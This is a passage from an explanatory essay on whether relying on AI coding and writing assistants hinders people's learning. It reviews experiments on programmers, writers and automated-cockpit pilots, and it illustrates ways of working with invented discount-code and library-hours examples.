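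This account fits both the large gap in debugging and Taatgen and Lee's theory that people build routines from steps they have carried out themselves. But nobody randomly assigned people to meet more or fewer errors, and the group without AI also spent more time actively coding. Typing alone doesn't seem to have helped, because the nine people who retyped the assistant's code scored about the same as the nine who pasted it.

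### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the AI group and sorted its members into six patterns of use:

| Pattern | What people did | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
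| Conceptual questions | Asked only about ideas and fixed their own errors | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Delegation | Had the AI write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Growing reliance | Began with a question or two, then handed over all the writing | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The groups cover 24 of the 26 people who had AI. The 12 people in the first three rows averaged 69%, slightly above the group without AI, while the 12 in the last three averaged 33%. This difference doesn't establish that anyone can avoid the harm by copying the first three patterns.

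The table can't show that, because people chose how to use the assistant. Someone who asks only conceptual questions is confident enough to write the code and might have scored well with any method. The people who kept asking the AI to debug took 31 minutes, the longest of any group, and may have asked so often because they were already lost. The groups are also tiny. If one of the two people in the first row had scored 40 points lower, that group's average would have dropped from 86% to 66%.

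Researchers would have to assign people to a pattern at random to find out whether it works. Sankaranarayanan did something close to this for the first pattern, and the novices who had to explain AI-written code were later better at repairing it on their own. This result is stronger evidence for explaining the code than two high quiz scores.

### Replacing practice or adding to it

In *AI Meets the Classroom*, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) distinguish using AI to replace one's own work, such as asking for the solution to an exercise, from using it to complement that work, such as asking what a function does. They ran two laboratory experiments with 176 students, nearly all of them new to Python or beginners. The students spent 45 minutes learning the language, some with ChatGPT, and then took a test without it. In both experiments, access to ChatGPT made no significant difference to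 the test results.

The laboratory's computers blocked copying and pasting during the first experiment, which the researchers hadn't intended, so they allowed it in the second. The average number of messages to ChatGPT rose from 4.5 to 7.7, and nearly all the extra messages asked for solutions. In the second experiment, students sent 42% of their requests for solutions before attempting the exercise.

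Students with ChatGPT completed 1.7 more exercises when they could paste, but did no better on the test. Among students who had completed the same number of exercises, those who could paste solved 1.4 fewer test questions. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that using ChatGPT's solutions in place of their own work lets people cover more topics but leaves them understanding each one less well. The comparison is imperfect because completing 18 exercises with ChatGPT's solutions takes less work than completing 18 alone, but it does suggest that the extra exercises taught students little. When the number of exercises was held equal, students who asked for more explanations also understood each topic better, though their overall test scores were no higher.

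Together with Shen and Tamkin's result on retyping, this suggests that blocking paste helps only if it makes people request fewer solutions. An agent that edits files directly removes that obstacle, since people don't have to paste or retype the code.

Lehmann and colleagues also studied 113 graduate students in two programming courses. The more closely a student's earlier homework resembled ChatGPT's answers, the lower that student's later grades were. Each fully copied answer lowered later grades by an estimated 2% of the available marks in one analysis and 6% in another, which used ChatGPT outages to estimate the causal effect. At 6% each, ten copied answers would lower a student's grade on every later question by 60% of the marks. That is hard to believe when the average grade was 95%, so the direction of the effect is more credible than its size. Students could also use ChatGPT on the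 later questions, so the grades don't measure unaided skill.

People can also perform much better with AI without gaining unaided skill. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which 487 Boston Consulting Group consultants did data science tasks outside their usual work. A randomly chosen group used GPT-4, while the rest used the web and sites such as Stack Overflow. The GPT-4 group scored 49 percentage points higher on a coding task, 20 points higher on statistics and 18 on prediction. Everyone then answered five technical questions without AI, and the two groups did about equally well.

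The consultants with GPT-4 gained a temporary ability and lost nothing they had before. But if working without AI had taught the other consultants as much as it seems to have taught people in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, they should have done better than the GPT-4 group on the five questions. The coding task may have been too hard for them to learn much from, since more than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics. Five questions, one of them about the chance of three heads in three coin tosses, could also have missed a modest difference.

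### When an agent writes the code

In the experiments so far, people asked a chat assistant for help. A coding agent edits the files itself, so its user may never touch the code. Shen and Tamkin therefore expect agents to harm learning more than chat assistants do.

In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. One group used an agent based on GPT-4.1. The other used a chatbot that couldn't see their code and gave only short, generic examples, so those students had to write or adapt the code themselves.

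Students with the agent built more accurate games in less time, but they scored more than 0.8 standard deviations lower on 12 questions about their own code. Half of the questions tested whether students recognised parts of the code, which favours people who typed it. The agent group also did worse on questions about what a piece of code was for, but not clearly worse on questions about what would happen if it changed, which are probably the closest to debugging.

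The students then had 20 minutes to add features, such as a reset button, with only the chatbot to help. The agent group did slightly better because it started with more complete games. Balepur and colleagues also found that agent users did worse than other students whose first games had been equally accurate. But a student who builds a good game by hand is probably a better programmer than one who gets an equally good game from an agent, and a 12-question background quiz may not fully correct for that difference. The experiment had no group without AI.

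Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through by sending the next prompt. The file-by-file group had only seven students, and they had also scored higher on the background quiz, so reviewing the changes may not explain their higher comprehension scores.

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, measured how much time programmers save by using AI and how much understanding they lose. Each of their 35 participants wrote one short Java program alone and another with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted faults in both programs, and in a third that the participant had never seen.

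| Program | Average time to write | Faults found | Average time searching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written alone | 24 min 41 s | 88.5% | 2 min 3 s |
| Written with AI | 14 min 31 s | 80% | 2 min 33 s |
| Never seen before | – | 66.9% | 4 min 8 s |

The assistant saved ten minutes of writing and added half a minute of searching for faults, but people missed about one more fault in every twelve. That may be a good trade for a small program, but not if the missed fault charges customers twice. Some of the advantage of writing alone came from memory. People said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering the original, compared with 34% in the AI-assisted code. They searched soon after writing, so the difference might shrink as they forgot both programs.

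People could pass the tests without understanding the code. Ten participants admitted checking the AI's code only superficially, and one said of a program that had passed, "That's a problem for my future self." *Faster but Not Wiser* (2025) reports a similar result for people who used GitHub Copilot on an existing program. They worked faster and passed more tests than they did without it, but showed no detectable gain in understanding. Those who repeatedly inspected and revised the code understood it better.

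### What engineers say about their own skills

Hardly any studies follow professional programmers over time. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) does, but it examines how engineers perceive their work and productivity. So much of the evidence that experienced programmers are losing skills comes from their own accounts.

Anthropic interviewed 53 of the people in its survey. One said, "I am for sure atrophying in my skills as a software engineer", but thought the skills could come back and said they no longer needed them. Another used to explore every setting of a new tool and could recall the details in conversation, but now had to ask the AI. Others did not think they were losing anything important. One said that testing ideas faster had helped them learn, and another said they had become worse only at less important work such as making charts. A senior engineer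 who had learned to program without AI said they would have worried more earlier in their career.

Some engineers worried less about their ability to code without AI than about their ability to supervise Claude, which takes skills that heavy use of Claude may weaken. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision". A few engineers still solved an occasional problem by hand to stay sharp.

These accounts are weak evidence of how much skill anyone has lost. The interviewees were the first 53 people to respond, they weren't anonymous, and their employer makes the tool. People are also poor judges of their own performance with AI, and developers have even been wrong about whether it makes them faster.

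The interviews are more convincing about what people no longer practise. When Claude debugs, it goes straight to the problem. One engineer, like Lambda, found that debugging by hand teaches people how a system works, because they read a lot of code and documentation that turns out to be irrelevant to the bug. *Agents That Teach* (2026) calls this incidental learning, and describes how developers used to search for answers, compare possible fixes and write one they could justify.

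### New libraries and general ability

These results don't prove that AI makes anyone a worse programmer. The participants in Shen and Tamkin's experiment didn't know Trio beforehand, so they had no knowledge of it to lose, and the quiz didn't test their general programming ability. A developer with ten years' experience could have scored 40% and still been as good a programmer as before. Balepur's and Oertel's teams measured how well people understood one program, which those people could have studied further.

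This objection is correct. The experiments are evidence that people failed to learn new skills, not that they lost skills they already had. They therefore give programmers the most reason to limit AI when a task involves something new that they will need again. Knowing 15% less about Trio hardly matters to someone who will use it only once, and someone who has already built 50 similar web forms has little left to learn from the next one.

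But these studies didn't measure general ability, so the objection doesn't show that it is safe. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of programming by prompt, bases its discussion of skill atrophy on "at least three empirical studies", which is little evidence for conclusions about a whole profession.

General ability also comes partly from learning particular things. Someone who works out why a Trio program fails may learn how programs that do several things at once tend to go wrong, and recognise the same fault in another language. A programmer who leaves every new library to an AI assistant for five years might never learn this. This is an inference from short experiments, and research on cognitive training gives reason not to expect too much transfer from one skill to another.

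Free access to generated code doesn't always prevent beginners from learning. *Knowledge Markers* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment by Kazemitabaar and colleagues in which novices used an AI code generator for introductory Python tasks. They completed more of the tasks than novices without the generator, and did no worse later when neither group had it.

### One feature, three ways of working

Suppose a programmer at an online shop receives this request: "Each customer can use a discount code once, until the end of its last day." The shop needs a record of who has used each code, a check at the checkout, an error message and some tests. The core of the feature is the check, which might look like this:

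```python
def can_use(code, customer, now):
    if customer in code.used_by:
        return False
    return now <= code.last_day
```

This version has a bug. If the program stores the last day as midnight at the start of 31 March, it will reject a customer who shops at nine that morning. The request also doesn't specify a time zone, and 31 March ends at different times in London and Tokyo. A current agent might well avoid the bug, but someone at the shop still has to decide which time zone to use.

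With full delegation, the programmer gives the request to an agent, tries a code in the browser and accepts the change. The programmer practices specifying the change and does a little testing. If the agent has misread the request, its tests may contain the same mistake and pass. The programmer might not find out until customers complain, and would then have to learn how the check works before fixing it, or ask the agent to fix that too.

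When generating and then explaining back, the programmer lets the agent build the feature. Before accepting it, they read the changes and write down, without using the agent's summary, what happens between a customer entering a code and the shop recording its use. Then they predict the results of some cases before running them, such as what happens at nine in the morning on the last day, or when a customer clicks "Pay" twice in quick succession. Both clicks might pass the check before the shop records either one. This exercises reading code and predicting what it will do, which is part of debugging. But the programmer doesn't write any code, and the agent has already chosen the design.

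To write the core alone, the programmer closes the agent, decides what to store, and writes the check and its tests from an empty file. They fix their own errors, look up unfamiliar syntax, and decide how to handle the double click, perhaps by having the database refuse a second record for the same customer and code. The agent then writes the checkout page and the error message, and reviews the check. The programmer practices design, writing and debugging this way. Nobody has tested this division of work, but the programmer still makes the errors that Shen and Tamkin think people learn from.

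The times below are invented and cover only the programmer's own attention:

| Way of working | Skills it exercises | Time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full delegation | Specifying, some testing | 10 min | The programmer may not understand the check |
| Generate, then explain back | Reading, some debugging | 25 min | No practice at writing, little at design |
| Write the core, delegate the rest | Design, writing, debugging | 45 min | Slower, and the agent's version may be better |

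Writing the core of a feature yourself takes 35 minutes longer than delegating the whole feature. Doing that for one feature a week would add about 28 hours over a 48-week year, which is reasonable for someone who wants to keep these skills, but doing it for every feature would be wasteful.

A programmer who has written many checks like this can reasonably delegate the whole feature, as long as someone tests the last day and the double click. If they will maintain the checkout, explaining the code back is probably worth the extra 15 minutes. Someone who has never handled dates or simultaneous requests gains the most from writing the core. If they can't get started, they could ask the agent how databases prevent duplicate records and then write the check themselves.

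## Staying able to write without an assistant

A weak argument can go unnoticed until somebody objects, because an argument can't be tested by running it, as a program can. The first person to object is often the writer, who finds halfway through a sentence that the reason doesn't support the conclusion. People who have an assistant write for them miss the chance to discover such flaws while writing.

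### What writing exercises

Suppose a librarian wants the town library to open on Sundays because people with weekday jobs can't use it. The argument sounds convincing in conversation. But when writing it down for the council, the librarian has to explain why those people don't come on Saturdays, when the library is already open, and remembers that the desks are full then. The real complaint was about crowding, which the librarian hadn't realized before trying to write.

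The proposal's points also need an order. If the proposal begins with the cost, the council will read the rest as an excuse for spending money, and if it never mentions the cost, someone will ask about it. To choose the order, the librarian has to work out which points depend on others. This often exposes a missing step, such as explaining who would staff the building.

Schneier assigns his students memos to make them do this kind of thinking. Tom Martin (2026) makes a similar point about lawyers in *The AI Law Professor*. He argues that they did their most important thinking when facing a blank page, and that a first draft shapes the decisions that follow. He considers an AI draft especially seductive because it looks like something a lawyer would write. This is commentary, but it fits the city-councillor experiment, in which people who began with the chatbot gained little from having more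 time.

Conversation can also help people think, and the librarian might have discovered the same gap by talking to a colleague. What follows matters mainly when a writer doesn't yet know exactly what to say, which isn't the case for a note saying that the lift is broken.

### Drafting, editing and commenting

How much of this work an assistant removes depends on its job:

| What the assistant does | Finding out what one thinks | Ordering the argument | Noticing gaps | Choosing the words |
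|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts from a short request | Mostly lost | Lost | Survives only if the writer reads the draft critically | Lost |
| Edits the writer's draft | Kept | Kept, unless the assistant moves things around | Partly lost | Partly lost |
| Comments, but changes nothing | Kept | Kept | Partly lost | Kept |

The table is inferred from what the writer still has to do, not from an experiment. The boundaries also depend on the request. Someone who gives the assistant a detailed outline has already done the first two kinds of work and hands over mainly the wording.

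When an assistant edits a draft, it can hide gaps in the reasoning. If it joins "people work all week" and "we should open on Sundays" with a "therefore", the passage reads more smoothly, but the missing step is harder to see. Asking for comments instead leaves the repair to the writer, but the assistant still does some of the searching for gaps, so it makes sense for writers to look for them before asking.

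*Prober.ai* (2026) describes a tool built on this principle. It comments on argumentative essays but will not write or rewrite any of the text. The paper cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which students' use of peer comments depended on the effort they put into working through them. A writer who pastes the comments back and asks the assistant to address them falls under the first row of the table.

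### Evidence that AI can teach writing

The best evidence in AI's favour comes from research on writing cover letters. *Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025; updated February 2026) reports three experiments with more than 7,000 people in total. Everyone first rewrote a bad cover letter, then took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words and making key information easy to find.

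In the first experiment, one group practised on a second letter with an AI tool that rewrote text according to the five principles. Another group practised alone, and a third skipped the practice. Then everyone had seven minutes to rewrite a new letter without AI, and most returned for a similar test the next day.

In the second experiment, everyone rewrote a letter alone and improved it a day later. Some used the AI tool. Others received comments and a rewritten version from one of 49 professional editors, who had 25 years' experience on average, and the rest searched Google for tips and examples. In the third experiment, one group only looked at a letter that the AI had revised.

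The advantages below are in standard deviations:

| People | Comparison | Advantage without AI, same session | One day later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,238 | AI tool over practising alone | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| 2,238 | AI tool over no practice | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 2,997 | AI tool over editors' feedback | 0.20 | – |
| 2,997 | AI tool over Google | 0.46 | – |
| 2,003 | AI tool over practising alone | 0.34 | 0.29 |
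| 2,003 | Looking at an AI-revised letter over practising alone | 0.37 | 0.32 |

The effect size was 0.38, which means the average person who had practised with the tool did better than about 65% of those who had practised alone. The AI group reported less effort, 5.9 out of 10 compared with 6.5. People who only looked at the revised letter spent about three minutes less than the group that practised alone, and learned as much as those who used the tool.

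When Lira and colleagues described the first experiment to 150 other people, 65% wrongly predicted that practising alone would teach more than practising with AI. The tool didn't seem to make its users overconfident. They improved more than the other groups but rated their learning and writing skill about the same as the other groups did.

The result is hard to dismiss because the experiments were large and Lira and colleagues had registered their main predictions in advance. But it does not show that AI teaches writing in general.

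Practising alone was a weak comparison because it lasted only about four minutes and produced no detectable benefit over skipping practice (a difference of 0.09 standard deviations). People who practised alone also seem to have received one AI-written suggestion afterwards, so the comparison wasn't entirely between AI and no AI. The experiment shows that a good example beats a few minutes of unguided effort, but not that it beats months of writing with a demanding reader.

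It also matters which part of the writing improved. GPT-4o scored each letter from 0 to 10 on the five principles, and the final score was the average. These are the scores from the first experiment's same-session test:

| Principle | Practised alone | Practised with AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use fewer words and ideas | 3.84 | 4.12 | 0.28 |
| Make reading easy | 6.03 | 6.21 | 0.18 |
| Make navigation easy | 5.56 | 6.17 | 0.61 |
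| Use enough formatting | 2.76 | 3.86 | 1.10 |
| Make responding easy | 4.45 | 4.66 | 0.21 |
| Average | 4.53 | 5.01 | 0.48 |

Formatting, such as bolding the most important points, accounts for almost half of the gain. Formatting and navigation, which includes using headings and grouping related ideas, together account for over 70%. Anyone can pick up these features by looking at a single good letter, which may be why looking worked as well as practising.

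The scoring may also have favoured the AI tool, since the tool wrote to the same five principles that GPT-4o graded. When Lira and colleagues checked for this, two human raters agreed with GPT-4o about as well as with each other, and a second AI model, Claude, also found an advantage, though a smaller one (0.28 instead of 0.38). They also asked people which of two applicants they would rather interview. Letters by people who had practised with AI won 54% of these comparisons, compared with 50% for people who had practised alone. There was no advantage over the editors, as both groups won 51%. So the tool taught people at least as well as experienced editors did, at a tiny fraction of the cost, but whether it taught them better depends on the scoring.

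#### How far the result carries

Everyone in these experiments rewrote letters that already contained the applicant's experience and reasons for applying, so nobody had to decide what to say. Cover letters are also among the most predictable things people write. A person who has seen one good example knows roughly what the next should look like, which isn't true of an essay on whether a city should settle a lawsuit. A one-day delay rules out that people were relying on something they had read minutes earlier, but it doesn't show what they will remember in three months.

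Contractor and Reyes tested a freer kind of writing after a longer delay. A week after the first session, students had 20 minutes to write a new essay on the same topic without AI. Those who had been free to use AI the first time scored 0.24 standard deviations higher, though the difference was not quite significant (*p* = 0.083). It was largest for the use of evidence (0.35) and smallest for organisation (0.15, which could easily be chance). These students seem to have learned more about their topic rather than become better at building an argument.

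A trial at the University of Minnesota had a similar result. About 100 law students took part, using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to the blog Midwest Frontier AI. University of Minnesota Law School's *Research Insights* reports that students who used AI to pull together legal materials did that task much better, and then did better on a legal analysis that everyone completed without AI. The researchers suggest that the earlier work gave these students a stronger foundation. If so, AI helped them understand the materials, but they might have no advantage on an unrelated case.

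Experience may also affect what people can learn from an AI draft. Contractor and Reyes mention an experiment by Autor and colleagues in which a drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior patent lawyers but not that of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers could tell which parts of a draft were worth copying.

### Evidence that AI can leave people worse off

The best-known study on the other side, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues, 2025), is much smaller. In it, 54 people wrote essays in three sessions while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Eighteen used ChatGPT, 18 used a search engine and 18 wrote unaided. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is linked. Its members felt the least ownership of their essays and struggled to quote from them.

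These differences were measured while people had the tool, or just after. The claim in the paper's subtitle, that users accumulate "cognitive debt", depends on a fourth session, in which people who had been using ChatGPT wrote alone and people who had been writing alone used ChatGPT. The former ChatGPT users still showed reduced connectivity in some frequency bands. But only 18 people completed this session, split between the two groups.

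Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?* reported scientists' warnings against reading too much into such a small experiment. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on*, the paper, set out the problems in detail:

- They estimate that a study with this design would need about 159 people. Some figures on individual essay topics rest on two to four essays per group.
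- Kosmyna's team may have run up to 1,000 statistical tests on the brain recordings, and it is unclear how they corrected for the false positives that so many tests would produce.
- In the fourth session, people wrote on topics they had already written about. No group met a familiar topic with its usual tool, so the effects of swapping tools are mixed up with the effects of familiarity.
- The results section reports that the former ChatGPT users quoted their essays more accurately than the other group in that session. The discussion reports the reverse.
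- Weaker connectivity doesn't necessarily mean less thinking. It could also reflect a change of strategy or lower motivation.

They also point out that the search-engine group quoted its essays as well as the group with no tools did. If handing more work to a tool steadily built up a debt, you would expect the search group to fall between the other two.

The study's best-supported finding is that people had trouble quoting essays they had written with ChatGPT. This isn't very surprising, because people tend to remember sentences they composed better than sentences they accepted. Quoting an essay also doesn't test writing skill. Later papers have sometimes overstated what the study showed. *Prober.ai*, for instance, cites it as showing that the effect persisted when people used ChatGPT only as a "thinking partner", but the experiment had no group with that instruction.

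A larger study, *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human’s intrinsic motivation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), examined ordinary office writing in four online experiments with 3,562 people. (This is a different team from the one that studied logic puzzles.) The tasks included writing a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. According to Fortune (2025), some people used ChatGPT for the first task and did the second alone, while others did both alone. AI improved the first piece of work, but the improvement did not carry over to the second.

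That is a failure to gain rather than a loss. The people who had used ChatGPT went back to working without its help, much as the consultants did after coding with GPT-4. On the solo task, their intrinsic motivation fell by 11% and their boredom rose by 20%, according to Fortune, although Wu and colleagues found that they felt more in control. The boredom could matter more than the missing gain, because somebody who alternates between AI drafts and unaided writing may find the latter dull and gradually stop doing it.

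*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a study of 117 people by Fan and colleagues (2025), which also found that ChatGPT improved participants' essays but made no detectable difference to how much they learned or could apply elsewhere. Participants also checked their own work less while they had ChatGPT.

### Form and content

Both sets of results can be right because people in the two kinds of experiment learned from AI under different conditions. Lira's participants had just studied five principles, and the AI gave them a worked example by applying those principles to a letter whose content they already knew. The test then required the same kind of writing, so nearly everything they had noticed in the example was useful.

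In the office tasks, AI could supply the ideas as well as the wording. A person who asks for a Facebook post and gets a good one may never look at why it works, and gets no practice thinking of something to post. The post also isn't a relevant model if the next task is a performance review.

This suggests that a good model teaches form, while handing over the draft removes practice at working out what to say. There is strong evidence that a model teaches form in a simple genre. The loss of practice is inferred from the work the writer skips, and researchers have barely tested its effect. The closest evidence comes from a few of Contractor and Reyes's students. The October 2026 version of their paper sorts AI users into narrower groups than before, and 9% had AI do the work for them. Their first essays scored 1.50 standard deviations above those of students without AI. A week later, writing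 alone, they scored 0.14 standard deviations below.

But 9% of the users is only about seven people, and they chose to work that way. Another 27% had AI both explain the topic and do some of the writing. Their unaided essays were 0.25 standard deviations better than those of students without AI, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no difference. So having AI write some of the text may do little harm to people who also use it to understand the subject. A proper test would randomly assign people to get help with either content or form for several months, then ask them to write about something new.

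Until someone runs that test, the cautious approach is to use AI for what it has been shown to teach and to keep practising unaided the skills it might weaken. A writer following it would work out the argument before looking at any AI text, then study the AI's version.

### One paragraph from claim to final version

The librarian's proposal shows how this might work. The facts are invented, and nobody has tested the whole procedure.

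**1. Write the claim and an outline alone.** The first attempt reads "open on Sundays, because people work all week". This runs into the problem of Saturdays, and the librarian changes the outline:

- Claim: open on Sunday afternoons instead of Monday mornings
- Saturdays are too crowded
- Monday mornings are quiet
- So moving the hours helps more people

**2. Draft alone.** The draft only has to be complete enough to criticise.

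> The library should open on Sunday afternoons instead of Monday mornings. On Saturdays people often can't find a desk, and many of them work all week. On Monday mornings the building is almost empty. Moving the hours would cost nothing, and more people could use the library.

Before asking for help, the librarian reads it through once as a hostile councillor would. "Almost empty" is vague, so they look up the number of visitors, which is about a dozen.

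**3. Asking only for criticism.** A writer can ask, "Tell me the weakest steps in this argument and the objections I haven't answered. Don't rewrite anything or suggest wording." A good reply might point out that the change might not be free, because staff may earn more on Sundays. It might add that the paragraph leaves out the people who do come on Monday mornings, and that the library could stay open late on a weekday instead.

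The librarian has to judge each one. The third is reasonable, but the library tried late Thursdays last year and hardly anyone came, so the librarian can leave it out of the paragraph. The other two are right. Staff earn time and a half on Sundays, so closing for three hours on Monday pays for only two hours on Sunday, and most of the Monday visitors come for a toddler group.

**4. Revise by hand.**

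> The library should close on Monday mornings and open on Sundays from two to four. By eleven on most Saturdays people can't find a desk, and many of them work all week. About a dozen people come on Monday mornings, mostly to the toddler group, which could move to Tuesday. Staff earn time and a half on Sundays, so three hours on Monday pay for only two on Sunday. I don't know how many people would come on a Sunday, so I suggest trying it for three months.

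The last sentence wasn't in the outline, and the assistant hadn't asked for it. While writing about a dozen Monday visitors, the librarian noticed there was no Sunday figure to compare them with. An assistant told to "fix these problems" might instead have written a confident claim about demand.

**5. Compare it with an AI version.** Only now does the librarian ask the assistant to rewrite the paragraph for a busy council without adding any facts. It might produce this:

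> We propose a three-month trial of closing on Monday mornings, when few people visit, and opening on Sundays from two to four. The wage bill would stay the same, because three hours on Monday pay for two on Sunday. The trial would relieve crowding on Saturdays, when every desk is full by eleven.

The AI version is better in one way. It begins with the trial, which is what the council has to vote on, and deals with the cost straight away. It is worse in two others. "Most Saturdays" has become every Saturday, and the toddler group, the people who would lose something, has vanished. The librarian writes down the useful lesson ("decision first, then cost"), closes the AI version and revises once more:

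> I suggest a three-month trial in which the library closes on Monday mornings and opens on Sundays from two to four. The wage bill would stay the same. Staff earn time and a half on Sundays, so three hours on Monday pay for two on Sunday. By eleven on most Saturdays people can't find a desk, and many of them work all week. About a dozen people come on Monday mornings, mostly to the toddler group, which could move to Tuesday. I don't know how many would come on a Sunday, but we could count them during the trial.

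These steps are too much trouble for a routine email. For a piece that needs thought but has a tight deadline, a writer can keep the first two steps and leave the polishing to the assistant. Someone facing an unfamiliar format, such as a first grant application, might do better to start by studying a good example on a different subject. They can learn what the sections are for and still have to work out what to put in their own.

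## How fast established skills fade and how often to refresh them

Someone who has written grant applications for twenty years doesn't need to study a good example before writing another, but if an assistant now does the drafting, they may wonder how long the skill will last and how often to practice it. Most research on forgetting is about people who stopped doing a task completely. People who use AI usually give up only parts of a task, so the older results are only a rough guide. The evidence on AI comes from very few occupations.

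### When a skill goes unused

Arthur and colleagues published the best-known summary of this research in 1998, using data from 53 articles. Tatel (2023), in *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay*, lists their results by the length of the break. The losses are in standard deviations:

| Time without use | Data points | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day | 3 | None |
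| 1–7 days | 89 | 1.01 |
| 8–14 days | 13 | 1.52 |
| 15–28 days | 19 | 0.93 |
| 29–90 days | 33 | 0.65 |
| 91–180 days | 7 | 1.39 |
| 181–365 days | 11 | 1.03 |
| More than a year | 3 | 1.27 |

Tatel elsewhere puts the loss after more than a year at 1.40. By either figure, the average person ended up about as skilled as the weakest tenth of the group had been before the break.

The rows show a larger loss after two weeks than after two months, which makes no sense for someone who simply stops practicing. This happens because each row pools different tasks, and about half of the data points come from breaks of a week or less, so the rows don't show how any one person's skill declines.

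Tatel instead fitted a line through the results of several hundred studies, all of them on skills that involve physical movement, such as medical procedures and sports. For tasks scored on accuracy, the line is approximately

loss = 0.25 + 0.078 × months without use

Training had improved accuracy by 1.49 standard deviations on average, so dividing the loss by 1.49 gives the share of the improvement that has gone. After three months the loss is 0.25 + 0.078 × 3 = 0.48, or about a third. Speed has its own line, which falls more slowly:

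| Time without use | Accuracy gain kept | Speed gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 78% | 89% |
| 3 months | 68% | 83% |
| 6 months | 52% | 72% |
| 12 months | 20% | 52% |

The published version of this work, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), puts the halfway point at about 6.5 months for accuracy and 13 months for speed. Arthur and colleagues had also found larger losses in accuracy (1.02) than in speed (0.33). So someone returning to an old skill may work nearly as fast as before but make more mistakes, and may assume from their speed that the skill is intact.

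These halfway points are very approximate. The margin of error on the monthly rate alone means the halfway point could be anywhere from five to eight months for accuracy, and from seven months to more than three years for speed. The length of the break explained only 14% of the variation between accuracy results and 5% of the variation between speed results, so most of the variation comes from something else, such as the task. Only 14 of the 493 breaks in the studies lasted longer than a year.

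The straight line is a simplification too. It starts with a loss of 0.25 at zero months, which suggests that people lose some skill quickly and the rest gradually. Hermann Ebbinghaus found a much more extreme version of this pattern in the 1880s, when he memorised lists of nonsense syllables and did most of his forgetting on the first day. After a day, relearning a list took him about a third less time than learning it had, and after a month it still took about a fifth less.

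Some of the evidence that earlier learning speeds relearning comes from early researchers who experimented on themselves, as described by Tatel. Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for two years and then retrained for 11 days. Hill returned to typing after 25 years, and again after 50, when he was over 80. People in these studies couldn't match their old performance at first, but they relearned faster than they had first learned. The studies included too few people to establish how much faster.

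Bainbridge worried about skills like first aid, which people need in an emergency, when there is no time to relearn them. Tatel cites a study in which only 5% of medical students passed a test of first aid and basic life support two years after qualifying in them.

### What pilots keep and what they lose

Airline pilots resemble people who work with AI more closely, because they fly regularly but leave much of the work to automatic systems.

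In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer reported on pilots who trained in instrument flying and then stopped for four months. The pilots could still read the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures and keeping track of the aircraft's position.

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) found a similar split among 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator with different amounts of automation. Only two said they ever practised with all of it off, but the group still controlled the aircraft fairly well by hand. On the arrival, for example, they strayed from only one of 48 assigned courses when flying without the autopilot or its on-screen guidance.

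Navigation was much worse, and only one of the 16 pilots completed the exercise without a navigation error. They had to find their way by radio beacons, without the flight computer and its map. All of them had trained to do this, but none still practised it. Fifteen flew to the first beacon, so they hadn't forgotten how to use the equipment. After that, four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, seven missed the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum altitude and six flew off on the wrong heading.

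Casner and colleagues also made one altimeter give false readings and disabled the warning system. All 16 pilots noticed something was wrong, but only 11 compared the faulty altimeter with the others in the cockpit, and 12 drifted from their assigned altitude. A programmer who has stopped investigating the causes of bugs might have similar trouble, even if they can see that a program is misbehaving.

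Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills by actively following what the automation is doing. If so, a programmer might get some of the same benefit from following an AI agent's reasoning as it works. But the evidence is a correlation among 16 pilots, and attentive pilots may simply be better navigators.

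Nobody had tested these pilots before they began relying on automation, so the experiment doesn't measure how much skill they had lost. The earlier four-month study makes a loss more plausible, since its pilots had been proficient when they stopped.

Hand control may be less durable than Casner's results suggest. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less precisely than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. Casner counted only large deviations, such as being more than 300 feet from the assigned altitude, while *Flying the Needles* measured pilots' average deviation from the ideal path. The two results are compatible if pilots become slightly less precise long before they make serious errors.

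According to Casner and colleagues, American rules let a pilot go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in conditions that allow navigating by sight. For flying on instruments, which demands more thought, the limit is six months. Even that is longer than the break after which Mengelkoch's team found a significant decline. In 2022 the Federal Aviation Administration recommended that airline pilots use their manual skills periodically, on the majority of flights. That advice is for pilots who fly often but rarely by hand, a problem that limits on inactivity don't address.

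### Why the colonoscopy study can't settle the cause

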